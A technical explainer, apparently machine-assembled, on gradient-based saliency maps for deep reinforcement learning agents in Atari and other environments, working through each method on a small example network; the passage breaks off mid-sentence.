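# Gradient visualisation of reinforcement learning agents: how its usefulness varies with the environment

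## Agents, environments and what a useful picture would show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent picks its actions with a neural network. The network's behaviour is hard to interpret because it depends on a very large number of learned weights, and no single weight means much by itself. Gradient visualisation is one attempt to make it easier to interpret. It takes the network's input at a given moment, often a few frames of a video game, and colours the parts that most affect the output.

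Researchers took these methods from image classification. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) gave a practical reason for applying them to agents. Developers mostly judge an agent by the reward it collects, but an agent with a high reward may have memorised a routine without learning to respond to the game. A picture might reveal this. Rosynski and colleagues also asked whether the pictures are equally good in different games. This is hard to answer, partly because people mean several things when they call a picture useful.

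### One step of Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. The game is the environment, which receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) describes the single function that handles this exchange in the standard software. The function takes an action and returns the next observation, a reward and a signal for whether the game has ended.

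The agent receives less information than a human player. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) converted the 210 by 160 pixel colour screen to grey, shrank it and cropped it to an 84 by 84 pixel square around the playing area. It then stacked the last four frames, because one frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The network therefore receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers and has no access to the emulator's internal record of the game. *IxDRL* (2023) used the same four-frame grey format for its Breakout agent, and Bista's textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still covers frame stacking as part of preparing the input.

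The network computes one output per action from those numbers. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout*, a page in its Atari documentation, lists four actions: do nothing, fire (which serves the ball), right and left. Each output, called a Q-value, estimates the future reward if the agent takes that action now, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. During training, it sometimes acts at random to explore. The agent receives a reward when the ball breaks a brick, but on most steps it receives none.

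In Breakout, the points for a brick depend on its colour. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 during training, so their network was trained as if every brick were worth the same. There is therefore no reason to expect a gradient map of that network to favour bricks for their point value.

### Policies, values and two kinds of agent

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from observations. Its quality depends on the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on with later ones counting for less:

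R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a brick broken a hundred steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as a brick broken now.

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out three quantities built on the return. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. (In this literature "state" usually means the stacked observation.) The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows its policy after that. The advantage is the difference between them:

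A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the ball is falling to the right of the paddle, and the Q-values are 6.0 for right, 4.5 for doing nothing, 4.5 for fire and 4.0 for left. For an agent that always takes the best action, the state value is 6.0, so the advantage of right is 0 and the advantage of left is −2.0. Now suppose the ball is moving up. The state value is still about 6.0, but the choice of action hardly matters because the agent has time to correct any move. All four Q-values are therefore near 6.0, and all four advantages are near 0.

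Agents differ in which of these quantities their networks output. A value-based agent learns Q-values and derives its policy from them. The standard example is the deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues. Wang and colleagues split its last layers into two streams, one for the state value and one for the advantages, which the network combines into Q-values. Some of the agents that Rosynski and colleagues examined have these two streams.

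An actor-critic agent learns the policy directly. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, whose network typically has one output for the action probabilities (the actor) and another for the state value (the critic), with all earlier layers shared. The critic's estimate serves as a baseline: if an action brought more reward than the critic predicted, training makes that action more likely. PPO, proposed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is also an actor-critic method, but its objective offers no further gain once an update has raised the probability of a well-rewarded action beyond a set multiple of its old value. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes PPO as using a learned value function to estimate advantages.

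### The environments

A few environments recur in research on these maps. Most are Atari games, which the Farama Foundation documents in *Pong*, *Seaquest*, *SpaceInvaders* and *Ms PacMan*. The number of actions in Ms Pac-Man comes from a Packt tutorial, *Creating a Pacman game in OpenAI Gym*. OpenAI researchers built CoinRun, a platform game, to test whether agents cope with levels they never met in training. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used the simulated arm, which has 26 muscles and 5 joints, in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

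| Environment | What the agent receives | What it can do | When a reward arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Screen with two paddles, a ball and two scores | 6 actions: move the paddle either way, with or without fire; fire; nothing | A point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle; a point lost when it passes the agent's own |
| Breakout | Screen with a paddle, a ball, coloured bricks and a score | 4 actions: right, left, fire, nothing | At each broken brick |
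| Seaquest | Screen with a submarine, divers, enemy submarines, sharks and an oxygen gauge | 18 actions: eight directions, each with or without fire; fire; nothing | 20 to 90 points for each enemy or shark; 50 to 1,000 for each rescued diver; a bonus for oxygen left on surfacing |
| Ms Pac-Man | Screen with a maze, pellets, ghosts and fruit | 9 actions | At each pellet; more for fruit, and for ghosts after a power pellet |
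| Space Invaders | Screen with a cannon, shelters, rows of invaders and their shots | 6 actions: move either way, with or without fire; fire; nothing | At each invader destroyed; back rows pay more |
| CoinRun | Screen with platforms, obstacles and a coin, in a new layout for each level | Run and jump | Only on reaching the coin |
| Simulated arm | A camera image, readings from joints and muscles, and the state of the task | Drive the muscles | Depends on the task, such as pressing the right button or parking a toy car by joystick |

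The environments vary considerably in how much they show on screen. In Pong, a viewer can name everything that matters in a few seconds. Seaquest has many moving objects and a small oxygen gauge, which matters because the submarine blows up if it fails to surface before the oxygen runs out. Rewards also vary. CoinRun's reward is sparse, arriving only at the end of a long sequence of actions, while a decent Breakout agent earns a reward every few seconds. The simulated arm's network receives part of its input as a list of numbers, so a map of that part is a score for each number rather than a coloured picture.

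### What a saliency map is a map of

A saliency map scores each part of an observation by its influence on a chosen output of the network. Gradient visualisations compute the scores by passing derivatives, or a modified form of them, back through the network. Perturbation maps compute them by altering parts of the observation and recording how the output changes. Beylier and colleagues treat layer-wise relevance propagation as a third family. This method divides the output score among the units of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the input.

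The choice of output can completely change a gradient map. Wang and colleagues mapped the value and advantage streams of their network for the racing game Enduro. When no car was close ahead, the value map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear. The advantage map showed very little, as expected from the definitions, because steering left or right makes no difference when there is nothing to hit. When a car was immediately in front, the advantage map lit up too. Two maps of the same frame can therefore differ and both be correct, so a map is very hard to interpret unless its output is named.

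Frame stacking can also make a figure misleading, though this is a smaller problem. A gradient map of four stacked frames has four layers, but Rosynski and colleagues usually show only the layer for the last frame. The figure may therefore leave out information the network took from the earlier frames, such as the direction of the ball.

### What "useful" can mean

A useful map may be one that is faithful, meaning that the network actually uses the highlighted parts to compute its output, or one that teaches the viewer something about the agent. "Useful" may also describe the method, meaning that it works as well in Seaquest as in Pong. A method can meet one of these standards and fail another.

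An edge detector is a simple filter that marks the outlines in an image. Applied to a frame of Pong, it outlines the ball, the paddles and the scores, and most viewers would find that a plausible account of what a Pong agent uses. It also outlines the objects in Breakout and Seaquest, so it is consistent across games. But these outlines are worthless as an explanation of the agent, because the filter needs no training and contains no information about any agent. Rosynski and colleagues report that Adebayo and colleagues, working on image classifiers, criticised guided backpropagation, a popular gradient method, for behaving much like an edge detector.

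Plausibility, the agreement between a map and what a person expects, is weak evidence of faithfulness. Researchers also learn little from a plausible map. A map of a strong Pong agent that highlights the ball may be faithful, but it only confirms what anyone would have guessed. The most useful maps correct a wrong belief about the agent, so they look implausible at first. A researcher who keeps only the maps that look sensible will discard these.

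Rosynski and colleagues preferred guided backpropagation because it picked out most of the features in every environment and did so steadily from frame to frame. These findings concern how plausible and steady the visualisations were, and do not establish whether the network used those features.

It is similarly hard to judge whether the method works consistently across environments. In the same study, guided backpropagation marked the paddle only faintly in Breakout, even for a well-trained agent, but marked the submarine strongly in Seaquest, where the agent was not well trained. The method may work less well in Breakout, or the Breakout network's output may have depended little on the paddle's image, in which case the faint marking was correct. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how much each network's output depended on the object in question.

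### Why there is no answer key

Nobody knows in advance what information an agent will learn to use. Mnih and colleagues gave DQN only the pixels, the reward, the signal that a game had ended and the set of possible actions, with no game-specific information or hand-designed visual features. The network learned what to use through training, and nobody wrote it down. This is what Beylier and colleagues mean when they write that saliency maps "lack ground truth".

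It is difficult to judge a saliency map against a list of objects that matter under the game's rules, because the agent may use information the list omits. In Enduro, the score display doesn't help with steering, so such a list would probably leave it out. But the value stream has to predict future reward, and a counter that tracks progress through the game could well help with that.

Memorised play is a more extreme case. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* warns that Atari games are deterministic, so an agent can reach top scores by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. The usual remedy is to make the game repeat the previous action at random, with a probability of 25% in some versions, but the version the Foundation calls the most popular does not do this. A network without memory would still need something on the screen to mark its place in the sequence, and it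 might use the score. If it did, a faithful map would highlight the score and not the ball. The map would look broken, but it would be very valuable to the developer because it would help reveal that the agent had memorised its actions.

Beylier and colleagues deliberately produced a milder case. They trained agents on a version of Pong with a second ball that never brings a reward, and the maps still showed persistent saliency on that ball. The researchers then ran 100 controlled trials in which an agent could play either ball but not both. The agents mostly played the rewarded ball, but they also continued to play the unrewarded one. The saliency on the second ball therefore reflected a real habit, although a test that treated the ball as irrelevant under the game's rules would have counted it as an error of the method.

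Faults in the network can have the same effect. While Rosynski and colleagues were building an agent with separate value and advantage streams, one version scored over 3,000 points, about as well as a comparable agent, so its score did not suggest a problem. But the map of its value stream was strong and chaotic. They traced this to programming errors in connecting a layer and merging the streams. Only the advantage stream had been learning. An observer who knew the game but not the code might reasonably have blamed the visualisation.

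The agents' behaviour settled the first case and the program code settled the second, and both are evidence from outside the map. Without such evidence, we can't tell whether a strange map is due to a fault in the agent or in the method. A sensible map is no more reliable, because an edge detector would have produced it too.

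## How the methods compute a map

Most gradient visualisations start from the slope of a network's output with respect to each number in its input. They differ in how they modify that slope as they pass it back through the network, and some average it over many inputs. In a small enough network, the effect of each change on the map can be worked out by hand.

### A network with two inputs

Suppose an agent receives two numbers, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and chooses between left and right. Its network has two hidden units:

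h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) = 1

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A unit is active when its result is above 0, so both units are active here. The Q-values are:

Q_left = h₁ − 2h₂ = 1

Q_right = h₁ + h₂ = 4

The agent therefore moves right. An Atari network has thousands of inputs and more layers, but each step below works the same way.

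### The plain gradient

The plain gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes very slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also serves to train the network, computes it for all inputs in one backward pass. For Q_left, the pass starts with a signal of 1 into h₁ and −2 into h₂, which are the weights of the two units in the output. A ReLU lets the signal through if its unit is active and blocks it otherwise. Both signals get through here. The pass then multiplies each signal by the unit's weights on the inputs and adds up the results:

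x₁: 1 × 1 + (−2) × 2 = −3

x₂: 1 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) = 3

The gradient of Q_left is (−3, 3). Raising x₁ slightly lowers the estimate for left, and raising x₂ increases it equally fast.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this gradient to map image classifiers. They justified it with a linear approximation. Close to a given image I, the score S of a class is roughly

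S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b

where w is the gradient at that image and b is a constant. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight tells us how much the pixel matters, so they ranked pixels by the size of their entries in w. In the small network the approximation is exact as long as both units stay active: Q_left = −3x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.

But the approximation only holds locally. If x₁ falls below 0.5, h₂ switches off and the gradient of Q_left becomes (1, 1). Raising x₁ then increases the estimate for left instead of lowering it.

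### Averaging the gradient: SmoothGrad and integrated gradients

In a large network, such switches can happen within a tiny distance. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved from one image to another that a person could not tell apart from it. The classifier gave the correct class all the way, yet the slopes for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. They conjectured that this explains much of the speckle in gradient maps, and proposed averaging the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

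SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

Here M is the plain gradient map, and each copy gets fresh noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues recommended a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and found that the maps changed little beyond 50 copies. For game agents, Beylier and colleagues used 20 copies and a σ of 0.1.

Suppose one of five noisy copies of (1, 2) is (0.4, 2.2), which switches h₂ off, while both units stay active in the other four. The average gradient of Q_left is then (−2.2, 2.6). This lies between the gradients on the two sides of the switch, and is no longer the gradient at the exact input the agent received.

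The noise can also produce inputs that no game would. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy copies fall outside the valid range of pixel values and add more noise to the map, as much as 12.62% of it in a simple experiment. This should especially affect games with black backgrounds, because black is the lowest possible pixel value and about half of a black pixel's noisy copies fall below it.

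Integrated gradients address a different weakness, which is that a slope can be zero at an input that clearly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output would be 0 rather than 1 if x were 0. Their remedy was to choose a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and to collect the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

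IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the chosen output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. For f, the method gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

In the small network, with (0, 0) as the baseline, both units are active along the whole line, so the slopes stay at −3 and 3. The scores are (1 × −3, 2 × 3) = (−3, 6). They add up to 3, the difference between Q_left at the input (1) and at the baseline (−2). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

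The scores depend heavily on the baseline. With (0, 2) as the baseline, the scores for the same input and output are (−1, 0), because x₂ no longer differs from its baseline value. For the same reason, a black baseline gives every black pixel in a game frame a score of 0, even if the agent relies on that part of the screen being empty.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind that meets certain reasonable requirements. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove uniqueness from four other sets of requirements. These results don't determine which baseline a researcher should use for Pong.

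### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes the rule at each ReLU. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, built it from two earlier rules. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at inactive units. The older "deconvolution" method ignores whether the unit is active and blocks negative signals. Guided backpropagation blocks both:

signal passed on = signal received, if the unit is active and the signal is positive; otherwise 0

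For Q_left, the signal of 1 into h₁ passes and the signal of −2 into h₂ does not. Only h₁ contributes, so the map is (1, 1), whereas the gradient was (−3, 3). *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of the method, describes a pixel as standing out only if some path from it to the output runs through active units and has a positive slope at every step. The only such path from x₁ to Q_left runs through h₁.

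Guided backpropagation discards negative signals because Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see which features of an image excite a unit, and negative signals belong to features that suppress it. They state that the result is not a true gradient. In the example, raising x₁ lowers Q_left, but guided backpropagation gives x₁ a positive score because it discards the stronger of the two routes by which x₁ affects Q_left.

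### Grad-CAM and its variants

The early layers of an Atari network are convolutional. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stopped the backward pass at one of these layers instead of continuing to the pixels. They then gave each feature map Aₖ a weight, which is the average slope of the output y over all Z positions in the map:

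αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ,ᵢⱼ

The Grad-CAM map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative results set to 0:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Selvaraju and colleagues added the final ReLU to keep only regions that support the chosen class. The output y can be any differentiable quantity, so the method applies equally to a Q-value or a state value. The map is as coarse as the layer it comes from, 14 by 14 in two of the classifiers they describe, so it must be enlarged to fit over the image.

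If we treat h₁ and h₂ as two feature maps with one position each, their weights for Q_left are 1 and −2, and the Grad-CAM map is ReLU(1 × 3 − 2 × 1) = 1. Enlarging the map to cover both inputs gives (1, 1). Grad-CAM cannot separate x₁ from x₂ here because both fall under the same position.

Averaging the slopes can also leave the map blank. If h₁ and h₂ are instead two positions in one feature map, their slopes of 1 and −2 average to −0.5. Multiplying both values by this weight gives (−1.5, −0.5), which the final ReLU turns into zeros. The map therefore doesn't show that h₁ supports left, because the stronger negative slope at h₂ made their shared weight negative.

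Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to combine the fine detail of guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM's ability to tell one class from another. A pixel appears only if it is marked in both maps, so detail from guided backpropagation is lost wherever the Grad-CAM map is blank.

Rosynski and colleagues added two variants in 2020. G1Grad-CAM is Grad-CAM with negative signals set to 0 during the backward pass, as in guided backpropagation. G2Grad-CAM multiplies the G1Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. In the example where the Grad-CAM map was blank, the slopes become 1 and 0, which average 0.5, so G1Grad-CAM gives (1.5, 0.5). This restores h₁ but also marks h₂, which lowers the estimate for left.

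The map also depends on the choice of layer. Selvaraju and colleagues recommended the last convolutional layer because they expected it to offer the best compromise between recognising whole objects and locating them. Rosynski and colleagues got their best results on game agents from the first layer and used it for most of their maps.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output instead of using slopes. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined it by a conservation condition: the relevance scores in every layer must add up to the network's output. Many rules satisfy this. The basic one splits the relevance Rₖ of a unit among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

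Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢₖ is its weight in unit k. For Q_left = 1, the contributions are 3 from h₁ and −2 from h₂, so these are their relevances. The relevance of h₁ splits into 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Inside h₂, the contributions are 2 from x₁, −2 from x₂ and 1 from the constant, so its relevance of −2 splits into −4, 4 and −2. The totals are −3 for x₁, 6 for x₂ and −2 for the constant, which add up to 1. The scores for x₁ and x₂ are the same as those from integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0).

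The basic rule fails when the contributions to a unit add up to zero, because it divides by their sum. The ε-rule avoids this by adding a small number ε to the magnitude of that sum. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the ε-rule to the last layer of networks that classify tissue images.

Beylier and colleagues used other rules for their agents. The αβ-rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

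Rᵢ = Σₖ (α × (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ / Σⱼ(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ − β × (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁻ / Σⱼ(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁻) × Rₖ

The signs ⁺ and ⁻ mean that only the positive or only the negative contributions count. For the Atari games and their own version of Pong, where pixels and activations are never negative, they set α to 1 and β to 0, which ignores negative contributions. For the simulated arm they set α to 2 and β to 1. In both cases they used a third rule between the first layer and the input, which splits relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the input values.

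For Q_left, the Atari settings give all the relevance to h₁ and then split it equally between the two inputs, so the map is (0.5, 0.5). After scaling, this map looks the same as the one from guided backpropagation. The settings for the arm give (0.2, 0.8). LRP can therefore give x₁ a score of −3, 0.5 or 0.2 for the same network and output, depending on the settings. A figure labelled only "LRP" omits these settings, which the reader needs to interpret the map.

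### Perturbation maps as a comparison

Perturbation maps need no backward pass, only repeated runs of the network on altered observations. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small patch of the frame I around each position:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen position and fades out around it, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its location less certain without adding a new object to the screen, as a grey square would. The score of the position is half the squared change in the actor's raw outputs u, before the network converts them into probabilities:

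S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

For the critic, the score is half the squared change in the state value. Greydanus and colleagues computed scores only at every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarged the result. One map of their 80 by 80 frames still takes about 256 runs of the network, while a gradient takes a single backward pass.

They argued that blurring is worth the extra computation because it answers a more meaningful question. A gradient may correspond to a change that could never occur in the game, while a blur is a specific change that a person can picture. However, blurring the middle of a large black area changes nothing, so the score there is 0 even if the agent relies on the area being empty.

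Two numbers cannot be blurred, so we lower each input by 0.5 instead and treat the Q-values as the raw outputs. Lowering x₁ changes them from (1, 4) to (2.5, 2.5), which gives a score of ½(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.25. Lowering x₂ changes them to (−0.5, 4), which gives a score of 1.125. This map covers both actions at once and marks x₁ as the more important input, whereas the gradient of Q_left gave the two inputs equal weight. Squaring removes the sign of each change, so the map does not show which action's Q-value rose.

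### The choice of output

Much of that disagreement comes from the outputs and not from the methods. Take the state value to be the mean of the two Q-values, as it would be for an agent that chose each action half the time. It is 2.5, and the advantage of left is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. The same two inputs then give five different gradient maps:

| Output | Its value | Plain gradient (x₁, x₂) | Guided backpropagation (x₁, x₂) |
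|---|---|---|---|
| Q_left | 1 | (−3, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Q_right | 4 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| State value | 2.5 | (0, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| Advantage of left | −1.5 | (−3, 1.5) | (0, 0) |
| Advantage of right | 1.5 | (3, −1.5) | (3, −1.5) |

The gradient of the state value gives x₁ a score of 0, even though x₁ determines whether the agent has any reason to go right. If x₁ drops from 1 to 0.5, both Q-values become 2.5 and right loses its lead, while the state value stays the same. Someone who saw only the value map would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores x₁, the input that matters most to its choice. The value map correctly describes how the state value responds to x₁, but only for small changes. If x₁ drops to 0, the state value falls to 2.

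With plain gradients, the value map and an action's advantage map add up to the map of that action's Q-value. For left, (0, 1.5) + (−3, 1.5) = (−3, 3). Sundararajan and colleagues list this property, linearity, among their requirements. Guided backpropagation lacks it. For right, the guided value and advantage maps add up to (4, −0.5), but the guided map of Q_right is (3, 0). A researcher therefore can't split a guided map of a Q-value into a part about the situation and a part about the action.

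Guided backpropagation also produces a blank map for the advantage of left, although both inputs affect that advantage. They act only through h₂, which lowers it, and the method drops negative signals. The advantage of right depends on the same unit with the opposite sign, and its map shows both inputs. A blank guided map is therefore poor evidence that the agent ignores an input.

For an actor-critic agent, one must also choose whether to take the gradient of an action's raw score or of its probability. If the actor's raw scores were 1 for left and 4 for right, the probability of left would be about 0.047 and its gradient about (−0.27, 0.14). In this map x₁ counts twice as much as x₂, while in the map of the raw score they count equally. The maps differ because the probability of left also depends on the score for right. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores because a network can raise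 the probability of one class just by lowering the scores of the others. Greydanus and colleagues also used raw scores and found that they gave sharper maps.

### From scores to a picture

A program still has to turn the scores into colours, and this step can change a viewer's conclusion as much as the choice of method. Rosynski and colleagues drew positive scores in green and negative ones in red over a half-transparent game frame. Greydanus and colleagues used red for the critic and blue for the actor, so their colours don't show whether a score is positive or negative.

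Many researchers take absolute values to discard the sign, which turns the map of Q_left from (−3, 3) into (3, 3). Smilkov and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the images. Absolute values gave clearer pictures for photographs, where a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce opposite signs. A positive sign was informative for the handwritten digits in their data, which are always white. Atari objects mostly keep their colours, so the sign may be worth keeping in games too.

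Two adjustments to the scores are common. One caps the highest scores, typically at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the map almost black. In an 84 by 84 frame, the top 1% is about 70 pixels. The ball and paddle may cover no more than that, so the cap could hide a difference between them. The other adjustment multiplies the scores by the pixel values. This gives sharper pictures, but some of the sharpness may come from the frame itself, and black pixels score zero whatever their gradient.

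When the input is a stack of frames, one must also decide whether to map each frame separately or add the maps together. Let x₁ and x₂ be the same pixel in the previous frame and the current one. The gradient of Q_left is then −3 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. The pixel therefore has a strong negative score in the map of the previous frame and a strong positive score in the map of the current one, but the two scores add to zero. Because of this cancellation, Rosynski and colleagues did not add signed maps across frames. Their Grad-CAM maps have no separate layer for each frame, since the first convolutional layer has already mixed the frames together. These maps can therefore also show earlier positions of the ball, which a gradient map of the current frame leaves out.

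How brightness is scaled determines which maps a viewer can compare. If a program scales each frame separately, the highest score in every frame gets full brightness, even when it is a tenth of the highest score in the frame before. Rosynski and colleagues found that this made the highlights flicker more. Scaling over the whole video gave smoother transitions but left some frames faint, which they took as a sign that the agent was less familiar with those states. A frame could also be faint for a simpler reason, such as the choice of action making little difference at that moment. Rosynski and colleagues preferred the whole-video scale for comparing value and advantage streams. In the small network, the slope for x₂ is 1.5 in both the value map and the advantage map for left, so a shared scale gives x₂ the same brightness in both. If the maps are scaled separately, x₂ gets full brightness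 in the first but only half in the second, because x₁ sets the maximum there.

Beylier and colleagues avoided judging pictures by eye and computed attention profiles. For the gradient, SmoothGrad and perturbation methods, they took absolute values, normalised each map, added up the scores S of all pixels p belonging to an object o, and averaged over a fixed set X of observations, usually 50:

profile(o) = (1/|X|) Σₓ Σₚ Sₚ(x)

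The LRP version used by Beylier and colleagues first finds the units in the last hidden layer that account for 90% of the output's relevance, then makes a map for each unit and weights the maps by the units' relevance. Their gradient version differentiates that hidden layer, so it shows what the layer responds to rather than what affects the score of any one action. A profile adds up pixel scores, so a large object such as the wall of bricks can get a high total from weak scores. They therefore rely mainly on comparing profiles between training conditions, where the objects stay the same size and only the agent changes.

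## What the mathematics predicts for different observations, actions and rewards

The formulas behind these maps contain quantities that depend on the environment, such as the size of the observation, the kind of action and the time until the next reward. We can therefore predict how a map should change from one environment to another. These predictions assume ideal or simplified networks. Researchers have tested some of them, mostly by eye and in one or two games.

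### Small objects and coarse grids

The version of DQN that became standard in 2015 has three convolutional layers. Their filters are 8, 4 and 3 positions wide and move 4, 2 and 1 positions at a time. A filter of width k that moves s positions at a time turns a grid of width n into one of width (n − k)/s + 1, so an 84 by 84 frame shrinks as follows:

| Layer | Grid | Pixels that feed one position | Share of the frame |
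|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 × 20 | 8 × 8 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 9 × 9 | 20 × 20 | 5.7% |
| 3 | 7 × 7 | 36 × 36 | 18.4% |

In the last layer, each Grad-CAM score summarises a window of 36 by 36 pixels, and a ball near the centre of the screen lies in up to 25 of the 49 windows. Late-layer Grad-CAM therefore can't locate a ball of a few pixels, even if the ball is the only thing the agent uses.

Highlights near the edges should also appear too far out, by up to 12 pixels. Stretching the 7 by 7 grid over the whole frame gives each position a square of 12 by 12 pixels. A corner position's square is centred 6 pixels from the two nearest edges, but its input window is centred 18 pixels from them. This shift matters in games such as Pong, where the paddles are near the sides.

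Rosynski and colleagues tested the prediction about resolution when they applied Grad-CAM to all three convolutional layers of a Seaquest agent. In the higher layers, the highlights were less precisely placed and more often inverted, marking the background instead of the objects. The comparison covered only one agent and was judged by eye.

The first layer gives a sharper map, but Grad-CAM weights each feature map as a whole, so two patches with identical pixels in every stacked frame get the same score if they line up with the grid in the same way. If two identical sharks are on screen and only one is about to hit the submarine, the first-layer map can't mark that shark more strongly, because a window of 8 by 8 pixels contains little beyond the shark itself. This may explain why Rosynski and colleagues found no visible link between the map and the chosen action, although they had expected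 Grad-CAM to emphasise the fish that the agent was avoiding or chasing. They too suspected the averaging in Grad-CAM.

### Observations without pixels

Pixels all have the same unit, but joint angles, speeds and distances do not. Suppose a programmer replaces an input x with z = cx and divides the network's weights on it by c, so that the output F stays the same. The chain rule then gives

∂F/∂z = (1/c) × ∂F/∂x

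An agent might receive a joint angle of 0.5 radians and a speed of 2 metres per second, and its output might have a gradient of 4 with respect to the angle and 1 with respect to the speed. Judged by gradient alone, the angle looks four times as important as the speed. If the angle is given in degrees, its value becomes 28.6 and its gradient 0.07, so the speed looks 14 times as important as the angle, although the agent behaves exactly as before. Gradient times input avoids this problem because the conversion factor cancels out, so the product is 2 for both inputs whether the angle is in radians or degrees.

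However, the product depends on where zero is set, so measuring the angle from a different resting position changes the product but not the slope. Many training programs avoid the problem of units by dividing each input by its standard deviation. The slopes are then comparable, but the standard deviation depends on which states the agent visited.

These results follow from the chain rule alone, but they affect how we should read existing experiments. The squared-weight rule that Beylier and colleagues applied at the input is even more sensitive to units than the gradient, because changing a unit by a factor of c changes the input's squared weight by a factor of c². Comparing the same input between two training conditions, where its unit stays the same, is safer than claiming that one agent relies more on its joints than on its camera.

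Grad-CAM does not apply to lists of numbers, because a fully connected layer has no positions to average over. We could treat each unit as a map with one position, as in the two-input example, but this would give a single number for the whole observation. For the simulated arm, we could apply Grad-CAM to the camera image but could not use it to compare the image with the joint readings.

### Influence from earlier observations

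A stack of four frames includes the recent past in the input. An agent that estimates the ball's speed has to compare the ball's earlier and current positions, so we would expect slopes of opposite sign at the two positions. Rosynski and colleagues used guided backpropagation to map the earlier frames separately for a Breakout agent. The ball's old position had positive scores, and negative scores surrounded its current position. This fits the prediction, although guided backpropagation does not compute a true gradient. In their other agents, negative scores surrounded objects regardless of the frame's age.

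A recurrent network carries information forward in an internal memory, so observations that have left the input can still affect its output. Consider a memory that holds one number, keeps 90% of it at each step and adds the new input:

hₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

The slope of the memory with respect to the input k steps ago is 0.9ᵏ. Over a long history these slopes add up to 10, and the current input contributes 1. A map of the current observation would therefore leave out 90% of the total influence.

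One might expect this to matter only in games that hide information. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, tested this with ten base games. Each has a version that shows everything the agent needs and a version that hides some of it. In Breakout, for instance, they made the ball disappear. They trained agents with seven kinds of memory and passed the gradient of the final Q-values back through the memory to every earlier observation. The share of the observation at step t is

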